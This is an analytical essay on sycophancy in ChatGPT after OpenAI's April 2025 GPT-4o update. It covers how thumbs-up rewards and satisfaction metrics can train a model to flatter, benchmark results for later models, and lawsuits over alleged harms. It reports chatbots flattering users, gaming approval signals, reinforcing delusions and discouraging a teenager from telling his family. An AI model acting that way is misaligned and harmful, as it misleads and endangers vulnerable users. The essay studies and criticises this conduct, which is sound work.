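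OpenAI now leaves more of the model's style to users' reactions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company removed most of its detailed style guidance, arguing that the model's manner should suit each person, as judged from their feedback and context. A few firmer rules remain. Users can ask for a particular slant, but the model must not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear.

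That division between manner and substance is right. My clicks are good evidence that I prefer short answers, but poor evidence that my business plan is sound. In training, though, a thumbs-up does not show whether the user liked the tone or the verdict, so a reward meant to teach manner can also teach agreement.

CNA reported that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition, and that the company is exploring new training methods to help them learn it. The October 2025 edition had a similar disclaimer, so this one is not an admission specifically about sycophancy. It is still a reason to judge OpenAI by its training and tests, and to give the text little credit until they match it.

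### Long-term satisfaction

OpenAI's only specific promise about rewards was to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This is a sensible response to one part of the problem, because praise that pleases a user at first may seem hollow a few days later. Measuring satisfaction later catches some answers that immediate clicks wrongly reward.

How much flattery later feedback catches depends on how many people find out that the answer was bad. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people with a weak business plan get a flattering answer and 100 others get a candid one. That day, 80 of the flattered group and 50 of the candid group approve of their answer. Six months later, ten of the flattered people have tried the plan, lost money and changed their minds, which leaves 70. In the candid group, 15 more have come to appreciate the advice, which makes 65. The lead has shrunk from 30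 people to five, but more people still approve of the flattering answer, because most of those who got it never tried the plan and nothing happened to make them reconsider.

Measuring users' satisfaction later can also favour flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants who used a sycophantic model were more willing to use it again and less willing to repair a relationship after a quarrel. Someone in that position might still be satisfied with ChatGPT months later, partly because they had fewer people left to disagree with them, and OpenAI could mistake that satisfaction for success.

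A three-month measure would also be hard to use in practice. A person may have received hundreds of answers by then, and a single rating at the end can't show which ones helped. To use that rating in training, OpenAI would probably need a second model that predicts later satisfaction from one answer, and training could exploit that model's mistakes just as it exploited the clicks. OpenAI also counted five major personality and helpfulness updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, or about one every ten weeks, so a three-month measure would still be running when the next update arrived.

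On the reason-indifference account, long-term satisfaction is a better signal of the same kind. It is useful because it makes approval coincide with good reasons more often. But a method that hid the reasons and kept people content for a year would still score well, so the selection process would keep it. Similarly, Gorin's politician uses sound arguments only while they win votes, and a longer electoral term would not change that.

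How much the change helps depends largely on what OpenAI asks people. "Are you still happy with ChatGPT?" measures approval, whereas "Did you go ahead with the plan, and did it cover its costs?" asks for a fact that a model could not change by being charming after giving bad advice. OpenAI did not explain in its first post what it meant by long-term satisfaction, so its promise could cover either question.

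### Should clicks train the model at all?

OpenAI says that user feedback is critical to its decisions and that it must interpret that feedback correctly. The April episode gives this some support, since user feedback was among the signals that made the problem clear to OpenAI over that weekend, after its evaluations had missed it. The company also argues that its tests will never catch everything, and that real use reveals subtle problems such as a change in tone.

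Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the postmortem but thought that "including thumbs up data at all is risky", because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, went further and argued that rewards should not come from users in any form. He reasoned that a model trained on maths scores may cheat at maths, which does little harm, but a model trained on users' reactions will end up exploiting the users.

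These positions are less opposed than they look. OpenAI's argument is strongest where staff read the feedback, while Lowe's and Shear's arguments are strongest where a training program uses it as a score. When thousands of people complain, an employee can ask what they are complaining about and decide whether they are right. When a click becomes a reward, people interpret it only in advance, when they design the signal and choose its weight. The training program then reinforces whatever earns clicks.

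Choosing one weight that is right for every kind of question is very hard. In the earlier worked example, the flattering answer scores higher overall once the thumbs signal's weight passes *g* / (*g* + *t*), where *g* is the candid answer's lead on the primary reward signal and *t* is the flattering answer's lead on the thumbs signal. For a recipe, *g* might be 0.5 and *t* only 0.1, because a pleasant but wrong recipe is of little use, so the threshold is about 0.83. For feedback on a poem, where there are fewer facts to get wrong and more room to please, *g* might be 0.05 and *t* 0.4, so the threshold is about 0.11. These figures are invented, but they show how a weight of 0.3 could favor the candid answer about the recipe and the flattering one about the poem.

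OpenAI could use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks only where users can check the answer, as with recipes and computer code, and ignore them for advice, feedback and personal matters. It could also drop thumbs-up clicks and keep thumbs-down ones. OpenAI defended the signal by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is no reason to reward a thumbs-up. But thumbs-down clicks are biased too, because people also give them to unwelcome news and justified refusals. It would be safer for staff to review the conversations that got a thumbs-down than to use the clicks as a penalty in training.

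Shear's ban would go too far if it covered all human judgement, since someone has to decide what a good conversation is. It is more persuasive as a rule against letting people grade answers about themselves, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures for Chatbot Arena give that rule some support. OpenAI could hire people to judge such answers and check whether any praise was deserved. That would cost more than collecting clicks, and the judges would lack some of what users know about their own lives.

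The remedies address the release stage much better than training. If OpenAI blocks launches as promised, a version as flattering as April's should not be released, even if trial users love it. But OpenAI did not commit in either post to changing the thumbs signal itself, beyond promising to weight satisfaction over a longer period. The best evidence that it had dealt with this part of the cause would be a statement of whether a thumbs-up still raises a model's score in training, for which questions, and by how much.

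## Checking whether the behaviour fell afterwards

OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, but ChatGPT stayed sycophantic because the March version it returned to was sycophantic too. The first measured fall came with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025.

### The months before GPT-5

OpenAI promised further improvements to GPT-4o in the 29 April 2025 entry of its public changelog, *Model Release Notes* (2026). The only later entry about GPT-4o itself before GPT-5's release is from 12 May, when OpenAI revised the system instructions so that the model would reliably call its image-generation tool. OpenAI listed no changes that addressed sycophancy in that period, though it may have made smaller changes without listing them.

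Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe some of what ChatGPT told people that spring and summer. It told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

Nobody counted such conversations at the time. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company did not yet search for signs of psychological distress. After GPT-5's release, it analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. There is no matching estimate from the spring, so we can't tell from this figure whether anything had improved.

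### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends, which summarized a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026. The predecessor was presumably GPT-4o as users had it in the summer of 2025, not the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn three months earlier. If the April update was more sycophantic than the version OpenAI restored, the fall since April was larger than two-thirds, but no published figure shows how much larger.

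The summary gives the fall only as a ratio, "more than two-thirds", and omits the rates before and after. The remaining rate matters more to users than the ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-4o gave sycophantic answers 15 per cent of the time and GPT-5 did so 5 per cent of the time, a cut of two-thirds. If each answer were independent of the others, someone who received 20 answers would have a 96 per cent chance of at least one sycophantic answer from GPT-4o and a 64 per cent chance from GPT-5. The improvement would therefore be less noticeable to someone who talks to ChatGPT all evening than to someone who asks one question.

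OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It now reports that its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99 per cent of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 per cent for an earlier model. This is a large improvement, but the figures come from OpenAI's own tests, which measured compliance with safety rules rather than flattery.

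### Outside tests of GPT-5

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* provides the best independent evidence on GPT-5 because it tested the chat interface that ordinary people use as well as the API. In the chat interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more. It still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn, and it was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back.

The average also hides large differences between conversations. GPT-5's mean score for how strongly it escalated a conversation was only 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.44 across conversations. Because the score can't fall below zero, a spread larger than the mean implies that most conversations scored near zero and a few scored much higher. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* concludes from the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 that AI companies' policy choices influence these behaviours, so at least part of the sycophancy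 was avoidable.

The audit compared some of its results with Spiral-Bench, a test that The Decoder describes. In the test, Kimi-K2, an open-source model, plays a trusting person drawn to conspiracy theories or grand ideas in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5 grades the replies, raising a chatbot's score for contradicting harmful statements and lowering it for flattery. Using an OpenAI model to grade OpenAI's models is a weakness, since a grader may be lenient towards answers that resemble its own. The audit used GPT-5 as a grader for this comparison, but not for the interface results above.

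Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a group that assesses technology for families, also found an improvement when they compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but that it could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company had made its safeguards in long conversations meaningfully more reliable.

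### Outside tests of later models

Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London tested five chatbots using an invented user with symptoms of psychosis, according to 404 Media. They published the study as a preprint on 15 April 2026. One of the chatbots, xAI's Grok, responded to the user's confusion with more confusion, saying that "Thursdays leak because they're watercolor gods". The researchers found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends, which gives no scores.

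Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found a similar improvement in the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or make users unhealthily dependent on it. Digital Trends gives no figures for this study either.

Improving on GPT-4o is a low bar, since a model could be much safer than GPT-4o and still be no better than its competitors. *SimAI* (2026) ran long conversations between 42 simulated vulnerable users and three models, and found that GPT-4o was the riskiest, Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest and Gemini 3 Pro was in between.

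Simulated users also involve a compromise. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 scripted messages, in which a person slides gradually into psychotic ideas. This makes the comparison fair, but the messages stay the same whether a chatbot encourages or calms the person. SimAI's users do react, so each model faces a slightly different conversation. Neither design involves a real patient, and the SimAI paper says that researchers still need to test whether such findings generalize.

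These studies are mostly about delusions, whereas most of the April screenshots showed ordinary flattery. On flattery, the evidence about OpenAI's newer models is less encouraging. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares ten models on conflicts at work and in private life. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, GPT-5.4 was in the middle, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most sycophantic. Many of the models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about work ones.

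Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but not GPT-4o. A second AI model played the user for five messages, adapting to each reply by insisting, citing its own experience or pushing back. The researchers used 390 scenarios to test for sycophancy and another 110 to test whether the model acknowledged what the person had shared, since a model can also fail by being cold. A third model judged each conversation by finding the sentence that most favoured the user's side and assessing what would change without it. The fault was minor if the recommendation stayed the same and serious if the user would have come away with a different message.

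GPT-6 Astra failed about 107 of the sycophancy scenarios, or 27.4 per cent. Grok 4.6 had the lowest failure rate, at 26.2 per cent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 64.4 per cent. Rates varied by three to five points between repeated runs, so Astra and Grok were effectively tied. Five of the eight models failed roughly half the scenarios or more. Astra, Grok and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which failed 42.3 per cent, were below that level, so GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently one of the five. If so, Sol still often gave way in everyday disagreements, even though it had improved on delusions.

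The rates don't show how often these models are sycophantic in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one of a pair of candidate scenarios, they kept that one.

FIGS comes close to a direct test of reason-tracking. One of its rules requires a model to keep its position when the user merely insists, and another requires it to change position when the user brings new evidence. No model broke the rule about evidence, but on average the models broke the rule about insistence in 33 per cent of the sycophancy scenarios. So current models respond to good reasons but often give way without any. The reason-indifference account also requires that training on approval produced this behaviour, which FIGS does not show.

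In 94 per cent of the failures that the judge cited, the fault came after the first reply, which matters for anyone testing a chatbot at home. CNN asked a single question after the rollback, whether its reporter was a god, and would have missed almost all of these failures.

The researchers also changed the system prompt. In one alternative, the factual prompt, they told the model to prioritize accuracy. In another, which they call optimal, they kept the rules about holding a position but added warmth and told the model to recognize what the user had disclosed.

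| System prompt for GPT-6 Astra | Sycophancy failures | Failures to acknowledge the user properly |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Optimal | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |
| Factual | 3.1% | 15.5% |

A few paragraphs of instructions removed more than two-thirds of Astra's failures without measurably reducing its warmth. Pulipaka and colleagues caution that they tuned the optimal prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Even so, the result makes it harder to treat the remaining sycophancy as a technical limit, since how much of it reaches users depends partly on the company's instructions to the model.

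OpenAI adds its own instructions in ChatGPT, so an outsider's test through the API may not match what users see. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the app with the API and found that social sycophancy differed between them. One of its tests, similar to the one suggested earlier for Nadia's quarrel with her colleague, gave a model an account of a conflict first from the person in the right and then from the person at fault.

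### Users' approval pulls the other way

Some users disliked GPT-5 because it was less validating. They said it was colder and they felt they had lost a friend. According to Liberal.gr, a Greek news site citing TechCrunch, OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but after strong protests it kept GPT-4o as a manual option for paying subscribers.

Unlike the people in the April A/B test, many of these subscribers probably knew by then that GPT-4o overpraised its users, and they chose it anyway. Some may simply have preferred its manner, which is reasonable. Others may have been like the user quoted earlier, who began accepting the flattery out of loneliness. We can't tell from a protest how many there were of each.

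Pressure also came from inside the company. By mid-October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again. That month Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set goals including a 5 per cent increase in daily users by the end of the year.

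OpenAI could have reached a target for daily users through faster answers or better search. But daily return by users was one of the measures on which the April update had beaten the other candidates. If staff compare candidate models on that measure again, a more flattering one may again do well. OpenAI's promise to let behaviour problems block a launch, discussed in Section 7, is meant for that situation.

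ChatGPT's tone then went back and forth. OpenAI released the chattier GPT-5.1 on 12 November. The reviewer in VICE's *OpenAI Updated ChatGPT to a New, Chattier Attitude. Again* (2025) found it more casual without being sycophantic, though its friendliness made him uneasy. According to its release notes, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026 and more measured in February. In early March it cut caveats from GPT-5.3 Instant, saying the update "directly reflects user feedback".

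Two weeks later, OpenAI reduced what it called teaser-style phrasing in the same model, such as "You'll never believe…". In-house testers had complained in April 2025 that the GPT-4o update was too eager to keep the conversation going, and these phrases also encourage people to keep talking. OpenAI did not explain how they got into the model's answers. If training or trials had again favoured whatever kept people talking, the cause of the April problem would have outlasted GPT-4o. But the phrases could also have come from a supervised fine-tuning set full of them.

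OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said only 0.1 per cent of customers still used the model, which Liberal.gr calculates is about 800,000 of its 800 million weekly users. GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model.

### The cut in flattery of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind its free service, to give shorter, less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the change covers free accounts, the low-cost Go plan and people who use ChatGPT without logging in. Plus and Pro subscribers get the new version only after they have used up their GPT-6 message allowance. According to Tom's Guide, the update should remove compliments such as "Excellent question!" that used to come before the useful part of an answer.

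OpenAI published test results with the update, but none measured flattery, and most got worse. Infobae cites the AI news site Mixed's observation that OpenAI's note contains no sample conversations or before-and-after comparison of tone.

| OpenAI's measure | Version of 7 October | Version of 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench (health questions) | 50.4 | 48.2 |
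| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The new version also made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. OpenAI shows these error rates only in a chart.

The fall of about three points on MentalHealthBench is probably real. OpenAI gives a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old score was equally uncertain, the difference has a standard error of about 1.4, and the fall is a little over twice that. Shorter answers leave less room for warnings and follow-up questions, so brevity may explain more of the fall than the missing compliments do. OpenAI made both changes at once, so its figures can't separate their effects.

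The update shows that OpenAI will now cut flattery without a public outcry on the scale of April 2025, but not how much flattery there was before or how much remains. Paying subscribers kept their existing main model, and OpenAI published no comparison of how much the two models flatter people.

### Reported harms

Journalists and families have linked deaths and mental health crises to long conversations with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had such crises, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The Wall Street Journal counted at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting after extended ChatGPT conversations in 2025, according to Digital Trends. The newspaper links several of the cases to GPT-4o, though other AI models were involved in some.

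These associations do not prove that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. People in distress may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, and with hundreds of millions of weekly users, some would have had a crisis that year anyway. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because causation has not been established, and notes that the scale of the problem is unclear. OpenAI says a very small percentage of mentally fragile users can have serious problems. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the risk, because between 5 and 15 per cent of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

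These cases are even harder to connect to the April update. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before OpenAI released the update, and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. If the conversations contributed to his death, the update can hardly be the main explanation. His case is a reason to examine GPT-4o as a whole, including the version that OpenAI restored.

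### The lawsuits

Raine's parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August 2025. By October 2026 at least 13 lawsuits alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. In all, private plaintiffs have filed dozens of suits blaming ChatGPT for suicides, mental health crises or violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

Plaintiffs filed seven of these suits in California in early November 2025, alleging negligence, wrongful death, assisted suicide and product liability. They argue that OpenAI released GPT-4o without adequate safety measures, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. In a separate case, the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman claims that ChatGPT contributed to the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. OpenAI said it was "sorrowful" and was working on safety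 improvements.

State governments then took up the complaint about sycophancy. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts under consumer protection laws.

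Arizona's complaint is the most specific about sycophancy. The state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, alleges that OpenAI concealed features that make ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. She claims that this design draws in users, including minors, to maximize their time on ChatGPT. Iowa alleges that the chatbot pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on the vulnerable. The eight states also accuse OpenAI of encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*.

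Mayes's claim goes further than indifference to reasons, because it alleges both concealment and a purpose. Concealment would be hard to show for the April update after the rollback, since OpenAI admitted the sycophancy within days. It would be easier to argue for the March version, which OpenAI restored without saying in either post that it was sycophantic too. The claim about purpose conflicts with Turley's statement that OpenAI does not optimize for time spent. The "Code Orange" memo was about daily users, which is a different measure, but Arizona could cite it as evidence of the same motive.

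OpenAI answered that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to KSAT's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). OpenAI also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. We can learn little from that average about the heaviest users, who had the worst outcomes in OpenAI's study with MIT.

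According to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, all the states' allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous. They want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. No court had established any of the allegations by mid-October, and Tom's Guide still described the litigation as under way after the 29 October update.
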